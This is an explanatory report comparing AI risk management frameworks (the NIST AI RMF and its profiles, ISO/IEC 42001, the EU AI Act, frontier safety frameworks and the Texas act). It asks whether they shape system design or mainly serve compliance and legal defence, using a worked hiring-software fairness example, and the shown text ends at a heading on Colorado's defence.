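# Whether AI risk management frameworks serve compliance and defensibility or practical design guidance

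## What are AI risk management frameworks, and what could they be for?

An AI risk management framework is a published structure for identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring the risks of AI systems. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have issued these frameworks, most of them since 2023. Some are voluntary, some offer certification, and some are binding law. Organisations that follow them produce many documents, including lists of risks, test reports and descriptions of what a system can and cannot do.

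People disagree about what the paperwork for an AI risk management framework achieves. It may help engineers build a better system, show an authority that the organisation met a rule, or protect the organisation after something has gone wrong. A framework can do well at one of these and badly at another.

### Risk and the risk management cycle

Most of these frameworks define risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes both good and bad consequences. The definition in the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, covers only harm.

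Neither definition specifies who bears the harm. The AI Act's risk management duty concerns people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Company risk departments commonly aim to safeguard the enterprise's mission, finances and reputation, according to *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a NIST guide for cybersecurity staff. Harm to people and harm to the company can differ greatly. For example, an unfair rejection harms a job applicant at once, but harms the company only if somebody finds out. A planned European standard on AI risk reflects this distinction. It is not for managing risks that organisations themselves face, according to *AI Risk Management*, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the draft.

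Frameworks divide risk management into different numbers of steps (Quinn and colleagues count six), but four activities recur. An invented company that sells software for ranking job applications can serve as an example.

Its engineers first identify what could go wrong. For example, the software might mark down people with a gap in their work history, many of whom were ill or raising children. To assess that risk, the team runs the software on 10,000 old applications, 2,000 of which have such a gap, and finds that it wrongly rejects 100 of those 2,000 (5%). The engineers must still judge how bad it is to lose an interview, because no test can measure that.

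The next step is treatment. The company could avoid the risk by dropping the product, shift some of the cost to an insurer, accept the risk as it stands, or reduce it. Here the engineers reduce it by retraining the software without the length of the gap as an input, and the error rate falls to 1%, or 20 people. Those 20 are the residual risk, the part that remains after treatment, and someone has to decide whether it is tolerable. NIST leaves organisations to set a reasonable tolerance where no law or sector rule sets one.

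Monitoring starts once the product is in use. Suppose a hospital buys the software, gaps turn out to be more common among nurses, and the error rate rises to 3%. The engineers then receive that finding as a newly identified risk, which is why people call the process a cycle.

### Four kinds of framework

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (the NIST AI RMF) on 26 January 2023, after Congress directed it to write one. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and suitable for organisations of any size in any sector. It has four functions: govern (policies, roles and culture), map (the context and what could go wrong), measure (analysis and testing) and manage (deciding on a response and carrying it out). NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists an April 2026 concept note for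 another on critical infrastructure. Version 1.0 is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work (ISO/IEC, 2023). It applies to organisations that provide or use AI. Adoption is voluntary, but an accredited body can certify an organisation against the standard, typically for three years with yearly audits (Dhiman, 2026). The certificate covers the organisation's processes and does not establish that any particular product meets the AI Act. In *Bridging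 AI Risk Frameworks*, which compares the standard with the NIST AI RMF and the AI Act, Dhiman calls treating the certificate as proof of legal compliance a category error.

The AI Act is a binding EU regulation, in force since 1 August 2024. Its risk management duty covers high-risk systems, which are AI systems with uses that the Act singles out as a serious threat to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission gives CV-sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. The duty falls on the provider, broadly whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. An organisation that uses the system at work is a deployer. The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life and to test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

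None of this applies yet, so whatever companies have done about Article 9 so far is preparation. In July 2026, EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they say the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

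Frontier safety frameworks come from the leading AI developers. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In these frameworks, companies identify capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, and the safeguards they must have in place for each before further training or release. The frameworks apply to a company's most capable models whatever their use, whereas the AI Act's high-risk duties depend on the use. The companies wrote these documents voluntarily and can rewrite them, but the law has begun to impose similar duties. A 2025 California statute requires the largest developers to publish a framework. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks to assess and mitigate those risks, and the European Commission refers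 them to a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 for practical guidance. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to fine them since August 2026.

### The usual documents

A risk register is a working list of risks. In Quinn and colleagues' template, each row covers one risk and has columns for a short description, the likelihood and impact, a rating that combines the two, the chosen response and its cost, the current status, and the name of the person responsible. The template is for cybersecurity, but the columns also suit AI with little change. The register is only a summary, so Quinn and colleagues suggest a separate detail record for the assumptions behind an entry, the people who took part in the decision, and the dates by which they promised to act.

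An impact assessment starts from the people a system may affect. It describes the system's intended use, the groups it touches, the benefits and harms to each, and the measures planned in response. According to Dhiman, ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment where a system could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, describes the method.

A model card is a short public summary of a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in a 2019 paper. A card covers the model's intended uses, the uses its developers advise against, its training and test data, its performance for different groups of people, and its known limitations. Developers of large models now often publish a much longer version, the system card, which adds the results of safety tests.

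The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market. This is by far the most comprehensive of these documents. Its required contents, listed in the European Commission's text of *Annex IV*, include the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, signed and dated test reports, the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, its foreseeable unintended outcomes, and a description of the risk management system. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

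### Three purposes for one document

Compliance means meeting the requirements of a law, standard or contract, and being able to show it. *Article 11*, in the European Commission's text, legally requires a provider to draw up technical documentation that shows the system meets the rules and allows authorities to check.

Defensibility means being able to show a court, a regulator or a board afterwards that the organisation took reasonable care. It overlaps with compliance, but a company may need a defence even where no AI rule applied, or may have to explain why it ignored an obvious danger even though it met every written rule. Some legislators have offered a legal defence to companies that follow a named framework.

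Design guidance is direction specific enough to change a choice about data, model, interface, safeguards or use. "Do not release while the error rate for applicants with a gap exceeds 2%" qualifies because an engineer can fail to meet it, whereas "Consider fairness" is too vague.

One document can serve all three purposes because they draw on the same facts. The hiring company's test result, with 100 wrongful rejections before retraining and 20 after, shows an engineer what worked, gives an inspector evidence of testing, and would help a lawyer argue that the company took care. Dhiman's scheme relies on this overlap. In its credit-scoring example, a lender keeps one set of model documentation, bias tests, decision logs and impact assessments, and uses it for certification, internal governance and compliance with the AI Act. According to Dhiman, reading from general principles down to test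 records gives design guidance, and reading in the other direction gives an audit trail. Reusing records to save effort is sensible, though Dhiman acknowledges that the scheme still lacks field validation. The scheme also assumes that people would write the same records regardless of who was going to read them.

A record that helps engineers improve a system is often not the one that best protects the company in court, especially when it describes known faults. Suppose that, before the retraining, an engineer at the hiring company writes in the risk register that the software wrongly rejects one in twenty applicants with an employment gap, that nobody knows why, and that the team has asked for another month. This may be the most useful entry in the file for the next engineer. But if the company releases the software anyway and an applicant sues, the entry is evidence that the company knew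 about the fault. A cautious lawyer would prefer that the engineer use blander wording or report the fault by phone.

Defensibility can also be a reason to record faults, though. A company with an empty register will struggle to show that it looked for faults at all, and a fault that it found, recorded and fixed is about the best evidence of care it can offer. A recorded fault that it left unfixed is more dangerous to the company, but it is also the entry that designers and users most need to see. NIST favours writing down residual risk because doing so makes a provider think through what it is about to release and warns the people who will use it. There are also good reasons to withhold some information. Quinn and colleagues describe senior leaders weighing the duty to inform regulators and other overseers against the need to keep sensitive information from competitors and attackers. Publishing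 full details of an unrepaired security hole, for example, would help attackers.

The purposes also differ in timing and in the detail they require. Guidance has to reach engineers while they can still change the design. Article 11 requires technical documentation only by the point of sale, so a team could meet that deadline with a file written in the final week that had no influence on the design. Article 9 separately requires risk management from the start, but an inspector who sees only the finished file may find it hard to tell whether that happened. An auditor reviewing forty systems needs the same headings for each, while an engineer needs the details specific to one system.

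### The ladder of effects

Whether a framework "works" depends on which effect one has in mind. Four possible effects form a ladder, shown here for the hiring software.

| Step | In the example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A record changes | The problem with gaps appears in the risk register | The register, with the date of the entry |
| A decision changes | Managers delay the release so that engineers can retrain the software | Plans from before and after the entry, or interviews with those who decided |
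| The system changes | The released version wrongly rejects fewer applicants with gaps | The same test on both versions |
| Harm changes | Fewer real applicants lose interviews unfairly | Outcomes among applicants, set against a comparison group |

Evidence for a lower step does not prove a higher one, because the process can fail between any two steps. Managers may settle on a release date first and have someone fill in the register afterwards, so the record changes without affecting the decision. They may order retraining that fails or that the team drops as the deadline nears. Even if the software does improve, total harm may not fall. At a 1% error rate, the retrained version wrongly rejects 20 of 2,000 applicants with gaps, but if sales grow until it handles 12,000 of them, it wrongly rejects 120, more than the original 100. Tests before release may also mislead. NIST warns that risks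 measured in a laboratory can differ from those that emerge in use, and that people can game the measures.

Losses at each step of the chain compound quickly. If half of all new records changed a decision, half of those decisions changed the system, and half of those changes reduced harm, one record in eight would reduce harm. These fractions are made up, and the true ones could be far higher or lower. But a survey that counts registers and policies measures only the first step, where evidence is also easiest to collect.

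It is also risky to infer from a fall in harm that a framework worked. The cause may instead be a lawsuit, a newspaper story or a better model from a supplier. To credit the framework, a researcher needs some idea of what the company would have done without it, and companies seldom record that.

NIST has not claimed that its own framework reaches the upper steps. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), it left the question of how to measure real improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems to future work. *Framing Risk* adds that using the framework will not by itself create the accountability, culture and incentives that effective risk management depends on. A January 2026 NIST report applies a similar series of steps to AI standards in general, from inputs and activities through outputs and outcomes to final goals.

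## Do the framework texts ask for records or for design choices?

A framework's wording partly determines whether it can reach the upper steps of the ladder. The NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act all call for written records and for decisions about the system itself. They specify in detail what to write down and who is responsible, but are much vaguer about how well a system has to perform. The AI Act comes closest to directing design, because it prioritizes changing the system over warning people about it. But none of the three sets an error rate that a hiring tool, for example, would have to meet.

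### The NIST AI RMF, function by function

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) splits the four functions into 72 subcategories. Each describes an outcome an organisation should achieve, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Organisations may adopt all 72 or choose among them. Thirty-seven of the subcategories explicitly include documentation.

| Function | Subcategories | Of which call for a written record |
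|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 3 |
| Map | 18 | 15 |
| Measure | 22 | 15 |
| Manage | 13 | 4 |
| Total | 72 | 37 |

Few of the 37 call only for a record. They usually pair an activity with a record of it, as in Measure 2.7, under which security and resilience "are evaluated and documented". The count therefore gives an idea of how much writing the framework generates, but it doesn't mean that half the framework is paperwork.

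Govern covers the whole organisation. It explicitly asks for few records, although the policies and procedures it calls for are themselves documents. Some subcategories are plainly about compliance, such as "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented." Others concern authority, including one that makes executives responsible for decisions about risk. Govern 5.2 is the closest to engineering. It calls for a mechanism that lets developers regularly build outside feedback "into system design and implementation".

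Map produces most of the background file. The team writes down the system's purpose, its expected users, the limits of its knowledge, the consequences of its errors and the arrangements for human oversight. Only one subcategory addresses design directly: "Design decisions take socio-technical implications into account to address AI risks." This means engineers should think about the people and institutions around the software as well as the code. At the hiring company, they might ask whether recruiters ever look past the first page of the ranking. This is good advice, but almost any team could claim to have followed it. NIST also expects a team that has finished mapping to know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

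Measure sets a threshold for safety but not for security, privacy or fairness. For safety, the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is safe, that it can fail safely, and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", although the organisation sets that tolerance itself. Under Measure 2.11, the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, so a company that found a large disparity and documented it would fully meet the wording.

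Manage covers what happens next and contains most of the decisions. Manage 1.1 calls for the organisation to determine whether the system achieves its purpose and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". Manage 2.4 calls for named people and working mechanisms to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. For high-priority risks, the organisation plans a response, which can be to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk. A company can therefore identify a serious risk, record it, accept it and release the product while still following the framework.

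NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) contains one firm instruction to stop. If a system presents unacceptable risks, for example because severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage those risks. This is about as strong as voluntary guidance can be. But the framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance, so outside the extreme cases that NIST names, the organisation decides what is unacceptable.

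### The Playbook and the Generative AI Profile

Most of NIST's practical advice is on a companion website, the AI RMF Playbook. For each subcategory it gives background, suggested actions, questions whose answers an organisation can document, and further reading. NIST describes the suggestions as voluntary and invites organisations to borrow as many or as few as they like.

Many of the actions would change a system. In its pages on measurement, NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook advises developers to look for inputs that stand in for membership of a demographic group, such as a ZIP code. They can then correct for bias in the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs. Another action is to define acceptable limits for performance and what to do when the system goes beyond them. An engineer could turn that into a rule for blocking a release. The documentation questions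 are looser. One is about the extent to which the organisation "identified and mitigated potential bias", which a company could answer with a page of prose or a table of results.

The Playbook does not rank its suggestions, which weakens it as design guidance. The fairness entry alone has two dozen main actions, and it lists setting a limit on disparities alongside sharing information and consulting human-factors experts. A team with only two weeks gets no help choosing among them. The easiest actions are often the ones that produce a document, so a hurried team could do a fair amount of what NIST suggests without changing the model.

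NIST's Generative AI Profile (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, 2024) applies the same four functions to systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers twelve risks, including confident false output (which NIST calls confabulation), harmful bias, leaks of private data, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Dhiman counts more than 200 suggested actions, and NIST labels each with the risks it addresses.

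These actions also mix design choices with record-keeping, though some are stricter than the framework they build on. Developers are to install filters against illegal or violent content, and to retrain or retire pre-trained models that perform outside defined limits. Organisations are to set criteria for deactivating a system and review them regularly. For risks above the organisation's tolerance, the profile drops the option of acceptance, leaving mitigation, transfer or avoidance. Other actions, such as documenting the instructions given to data annotators, only create records.

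A few actions connect a record to a decision, which is rarer and probably more useful. One is to share test results with the people who can approve a release. Another is to verify and document that the results of public feedback exercises were used in design choices and in "go" or "no-go" decisions. A reader of that document could see whether the feedback had any effect, which they could not learn from a list of completed exercises.

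The profile has gaps that follow from how NIST wrote it. The working group behind it concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing, and incident disclosure. NIST also left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The profile's discussion of biological weapons relies on studies that found language models gave minimal help beyond a search engine, but the models tested are now several generations old.

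### ISO/IEC 42001

Unlike NIST's framework, the international standard has requirements that an organisation can fail to meet. Davies notes in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* that anyone seeking a certificate must implement them.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which Dhiman describes as following a Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle. The organisation first examines its circumstances and decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Senior managers issue an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation then plans how to assess and treat risks, provides competent staff and other resources, and carries out the plan. Later clauses require it to monitor the results, audit itself, hold a management review and correct any shortcomings.

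If the hiring company's own procedure requires a fairness test before every release, and an internal audit finds a release that went out without one, the company must deal with the lapse and consider what caused it. This could lead to a better product, but the clause applies because the test was missed, even if the software turns out to be perfectly fair.

Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives. They cover policies, internal roles, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for outsiders, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. An organisation does not have to use them all, but it compares the measures it has chosen with the list and writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it has adopted and justifies any it has left out. Other annexes give guidance on implementation and list sources of AI risk, such as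 a model's performance drifting over time.

Several controls affect engineering directly. One requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate a system, and to specify criteria. Another requires it to define the quality of data it needs and to make sure that the data meet that definition. These controls require more than documentation, because a company that sets a strict criterion and ignores it breaches its own management system. But the standard does not specify how strict the criteria should be, so a company can set lax criteria that are easy to meet.

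This also explains why the certificate belongs to an organisation. Nearly every requirement describes something the organisation does, such as assigning a role, running an assessment or keeping a record. To certify the hiring software itself, an auditor would need requirements for the software, such as a maximum difference in error rates, and the standard has none. The structure comes from older management standards, and Dhiman notes that ISO/IEC 42001 shares it with ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. An ISO 9001 certificate shows that a manufacturer has a system for managing quality, but a customer still has to check the quality of the products.

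### Articles 9 and 11 of the AI Act

The AI Act regulates the system and the company that puts it on the market, so it can set requirements for a particular piece of software. The duties described here will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Article 9, in the European Commission's text, sets out a process that the provider must repeat throughout the system's life. The provider first identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It then estimates and evaluates those risks, along with the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For instance, a hospital might treat the hiring software's ranking as an automatic cut-off even though the instructions describe it as an aid to recruiters. The provider must also evaluate any further risks that appear in monitoring data collected after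 the sale. Finally, it adopts measures to address the risks it has found.

The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design and development, or by supplying adequate technical information. Article 9 does not require the provider to address harm that comes from an employer's decision to hire fewer people.

Article 9 then gives an order for the measures:

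1. The provider eliminates or reduces the risk through design and development, as far as that is technically feasible.
2. For risks that it cannot eliminate, it adds mitigation and control measures where appropriate.
3. It gives deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

At the hiring company, retraining the software without the length of the employment gap is a design change. Sending every rejected applicant with a gap to a human recruiter is a control. Telling the hospital that the software is less reliable for such applicants is information. The order matters because information is by far the cheapest of the three, and a company under pressure would be tempted to stop there. If retraining is feasible, a warning in the manual is not enough. EU law on medical devices also uses this order. The order is the part of the three texts most likely to settle an argument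 between an engineer who wants to fix a fault and a manager who wants only to disclose it.

How much Article 9 requires depends on some vague terms. A provider can argue over what is "technically feasible". The risk that remains after all the measures, both from each hazard and overall, must be acceptable, but the article does not define "acceptable". The provider must set metrics and thresholds before testing, and they must be appropriate to the system's purpose. Setting the threshold first prevents a company from running the test and then declaring any result good enough, but the company can still choose an easy threshold. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

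Article 11 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation up to date, and much of what Annex IV requires in it concerns design choices. The documentation must explain what the system optimises for, the assumptions behind the main design choices, any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements, and why the performance metrics suit the particular system. Someone who has to justify a metric in writing may notice that it is a poor one, so a duty to document can prompt a design decision. However, Annex IV does not require the choices to be good. That requirement has to come from Article 9 and the articles around it, including Article 10 on data and Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

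### One matter through all three texts: error rates across groups

Even calculating an "error rate" requires choosing a denominator. In the hiring company's test, the original software wrongly rejected 100 of the 2,000 applicants with an employment gap. Suppose 400 of those 2,000 were suitable. The 100 errors are then 5% of all applicants with a gap, but 25% of the suitable ones, who are the only people the software could wrongly reject. Suppose also that 2,400 of the 8,000 applicants without a gap were suitable, and that the software wrongly rejected 120, or 5%, of those suitable applicants.

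Retraining cut the 100 errors to 20, which is 5% of the 400. The rate is now the same for both groups, and the software satisfies a measure called equal opportunity, under which suitable people in each group have the same chance of selection:

P(selected | suitable, gap) = P(selected | suitable, no gap) = 95%

Demographic parity, another common measure, compares selection rates for everyone in each group, suitable or not. Suppose the software also shortlists 40 unsuitable applicants with a gap and 140 without one. After retraining, it selects 420 of the 2,000 people with a gap (21%) and 2,420 of the 8,000 others (about 30%). The improved software still has a nine-point disparity by this measure.

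NIST's framework requires neither measure. NIST names both in the Playbook, along with several others, and recommends developing further metrics with the affected communities. It also suggests that the organisation define an acceptable level of difference and the actions to take if the system exceeds it. This is a design rule with only the numbers missing. But NIST lists business requirements alongside law and ethics as considerations for setting the level, so a company could choose a lenient limit because a strict one would delay the launch.

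Under ISO/IEC 42001, the hiring company would consider effects on groups in its impact assessment and write criteria for validating the software. One criterion might be that the rejection rate for suitable applicants with gaps must be no more than two percentage points above the rate for others. An auditor could compare the test results with that figure. If the company wrote only that the team should "monitor fairness", the auditor could check little beyond whether someone had done any monitoring.

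Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider to examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. An employment gap may be a proxy for sex or disability, although it is not itself a protected characteristic. Article 9 requires the provider to set the metric and threshold in advance and to put design changes ahead of other measures. Annex IV requires the file to include the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory effects and the system's accuracy for particular groups.

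| Text | Metric | Threshold | If the system misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | The organisation chooses | The organisation's own risk tolerance | Managers decide whether to proceed |
| NIST Playbook | Suggests several, including equal opportunity and demographic parity | The organisation defines an acceptable difference | The organisation follows the actions it defined |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation chooses | The organisation writes its own criteria | The organisation corrects the failure to follow its own rules |
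| EU AI Act | The provider chooses before testing | The provider sets it before testing | The provider must reduce the risk, by design where feasible, until what remains is acceptable |

In every row, the company chooses its own metric and threshold, but the texts differ in how tightly they bind the company afterwards. A provider under the AI Act that missed its own threshold and sold the software anyway would struggle to argue that the remaining risk was acceptable, and its own file would contain the evidence. A company that missed its threshold under the NIST framework could revise its risk tolerance.

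### Why the drafters left the numbers open

NIST gives several reasons for not setting a fixed acceptable level of risk. It considers that level highly dependent on the application and expects it to change as technology and norms change. The framework is for every sector, and an error rate that is harmless in a music recommender could be disastrous in a hospital. Experts have also not agreed on reliable ways to measure many of the risks, so a fixed number might make a bad test look more precise than it is.

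Another reason is that desirable properties conflict. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which affects its fairness. Measurement can reveal the trade-off, but NIST says the right way to resolve it depends on the values at stake in each setting. It leaves the choice of metrics and exact thresholds to human judgement.

Fairness raises a further difficulty, which NIST explains in a footnote to the Generative AI Profile. Calling something a harm means that it leaves people worse off than some baseline, and people disagree about which baseline to use for a disparity between groups. If human recruiters had been rejecting 40% of suitable applicants with gaps, the original software's 25% rejection rate would be an improvement, but it would still be five times the rate for everyone else. NIST avoids the dispute by using examples in which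 people end up worse off than they would have been without an AI system.

The EU AI Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to European standards, which will give companies that follow them a presumption of conformity with the law. Those standards are late, so for now a provider preparing for Article 9 has to work out for itself what threshold is appropriate.

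These are good arguments against a single number for every AI system, but weaker arguments for leaving the procedure open too. A framework could require a company to fix its threshold before testing, name the person who may waive it, and hold back any system that misses it, without specifying a figure. Article 9 requires the threshold to be set before testing. NIST includes limits and planned responses among its optional suggestions, and it could have made them part of the framework's core outcomes without deciding anything about values. NIST does acknowledge that where the problem of specifying a risk tolerance remains unresolved, a risk management framework may not yet be readily usable for reducing the risk.

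### NIST's work in 2026

In August 2026, NIST's site still carried version 1.0 of the AI RMF, with a notice that a revision was in progress, although some web pages describe an "AI RMF 2.0" as if it had already been published. A revised Playbook will follow once the framework is finished. The White House's order to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion clearly affects Govern 3, which prioritizes them in the workforce. The order does not name fairness testing, so Measure 2.11 could stay as it is, but this will be uncertain until NIST publishes the new text.

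NIST has been working on how organisations should test their systems. It released a draft, AI 200-2, on 7 August 2026 and accepted public comments until 6 October. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The resulting assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data about whatever the organisation wants to measure.

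*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) describes the stages as beginning with articulating objectives and ending with interpreting the results. For the hiring software, the company would first decide what it needs to know, perhaps whether recruiters using the ranking overlook suitable people with gaps in their work history. It would then choose measurements, run the tests and work out what the results do and do not establish. The draft does not set standard tests that every system must pass. It also warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less informative once people treat it as a target.

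Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, welcomes this. After years of technology risk assessments, Marks has found that organisations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Marks thinks a universal test would make that worse, and that compliance departments should resist turning the new method into another checklist. The worry is reasonable, but flexibility has a similar problem. A company that designs its own examination can design one it expects to pass, and documenting a four-stage process would make the result look more impressive. Marks suggests asking why the company chose its measurements and what it left untested, but this works only if the person asking has the authority to reject the answer.

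NIST is also writing "zero drafts" for future standards, preliminary texts that it plans to hand over to standards bodies. The first full one, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, was released in July 2026. According to NIST's project page, it provides templates for describing models and datasets to the public and lists the fields that a document should or could include. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* reports that NIST hopes the templates will make documents easier to compare and give organisations with few resources a place to start.

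A second zero draft, on testing, exists only as an outline. In it, NIST says that AI is developing too fast, and testing methods are changing too much, for the standard to prescribe particular methods. NIST instead plans a high-level text that helps practitioners design their own. Developers will therefore find concrete NIST instructions sooner for describing a model publicly than for testing it.

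## How does following a framework protect a company in law?

A framework that lets a company choose its own thresholds can still help the company in court. Judges and regulators often have to decide whether a company took reasonable care, and they can compare its conduct with a published framework. Some legislators have also made following a framework part of a statutory defence. But these defences usually apply to only one kind of lawsuit, and the records a company needs to prove them can also help its opponents.

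### Four legal routes

In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused the harm by that failure. A framework can be evidence of what a careful company does, even if no statute mentions the framework. The company may argue that it followed the NIST AI RMF, and the injured person may point to a step it skipped. The court doesn't have to accept either argument. In a 1932 American case about barges lost in a storm, Judge Learned Hand held the tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugboat owners supplied them at the time. A court could likewise decide that a whole industry tests its AI too little.

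In a 1947 case, Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A company should take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose a hospital's software for ranking emergency patients has a 2% chance each year of delaying treatment for someone seriously ill, at a loss of $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. If an alarm costing $20,000 a year would prevent the delay, leaving it out is unreasonable by this test. Courts seldom calculate so exactly. But a risk register contains the figures used in the formula, so a diligent company may already have done the calculation a claimant would use against it.

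A legislature can strengthen the company's position with a rebuttable presumption. The court then assumes that the company took reasonable care unless the other side proves that it did not. This helps most when there is little evidence, and much less when the other side has, for example, an email in which a manager dismisses a known danger.

An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even after the other side has proved a violation. But the company normally has to prove every element of the defence, so it needs good records.

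Under the EU's presumption of conformity, authorities presume that a provider following a qualifying standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still show otherwise, and the presumption does not stop an injured person from claiming compensation. A standard qualifies if European standards bodies write it at the European Commission's request and the Commission accepts it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 does not have this status, and no other AI standard appears to have it yet.

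### The Texas act

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has been in force since 1 January 2026. Most of its prohibitions depend on intent. For example, a company may not develop or deploy AI with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. The attorney general enforces the act, and individuals cannot sue under it.

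The Texas act's intent requirement protects companies even before they raise a defence. Under the act, a disparate impact (a practice that disadvantages one group more than another, whatever the motive) does not by itself demonstrate an intent to discriminate. If the hiring software rejected suitable women five times as often as suitable men and the company had never checked, the company probably would not have violated the act and would need no defence.

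A company that does violate the act is not liable if it "discovers a violation" in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, deployer or other person who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- an internal review process, if the company "substantially complies" with a recognised AI risk framework

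The act names the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile for the last of these and also accepts other nationally or internationally recognised frameworks.

Law firms disagree about whether substantial compliance with the NIST profile is a defence in its own right or whether the company must also have discovered the violation itself. The wording supports the second, stricter reading, because the framework appears in a list of ways to discover a violation, and its only function there is to make an internal review qualify as one of them. A defendant could argue that the legislature was unlikely to have named a federal document for so small a purpose, since testing and feedback qualify without any framework.

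The difference matters to a company that follows the profile carefully but learns of a violation only from the attorney general's letter. On the stricter reading, following the profile does not protect it. But the act does not specify when the company must discover the violation, and a bold defendant might argue that the letter counts as feedback from a person who believes a violation has occurred. If a court accepted that, the discovery requirement would have very little effect.

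The defence also does not require the company to fix anything. Read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation through testing and left the system running. A court might avoid that result, but it would have to add a condition that the legislature left out.

"Substantially complies" is also hard to apply to the profile, because NIST did not write its suggestions as a pass-or-fail test. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could at least produce an outside auditor's finding. The ranking software might not be generative AI, in which case its maker would do better to rely on a different framework.

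Companies can also avoid liability without adopting a framework. The act presumes that everyone used reasonable care, whether or not they followed a framework. The attorney general must give written notice of a violation and wait 60 days before suing. If the company cures the violation in that time, documents how it did so and makes any necessary changes to its internal policies, the attorney general cannot sue. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

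A framework may be more useful during the investigation. After receiving a complaint through the official website, the attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, evaluation metrics, known limitations, safeguards, and monitoring. Most of this would appear in a good model card. A company that keeps one can answer quickly and consistently, though it also gives the attorney general its own list of the system's known faults.

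No court appears to have ruled on the defence. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 October 2026. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that he wants a court-appointed evaluator to approve new models. But the suit may never test the defence, which covers only actions under the AI act. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes the allegations as breaches of consumer protection laws.

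That limit matters because the attorney general can choose which law to use. According to *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026), Attorney General Paxton increasingly relies on the state's broad deceptive trade practices law in cases against technology companies. Texas was also pursuing companies over misleading claims about AI before the new act. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* lists a September 2024 settlement with a generative AI healthcare company over allegedly false statements about its products. A woman who lost an interview because of the hiring software could also sue under federal employment law, where the Texas defence would not apply.

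### Colorado's defence and its repeal

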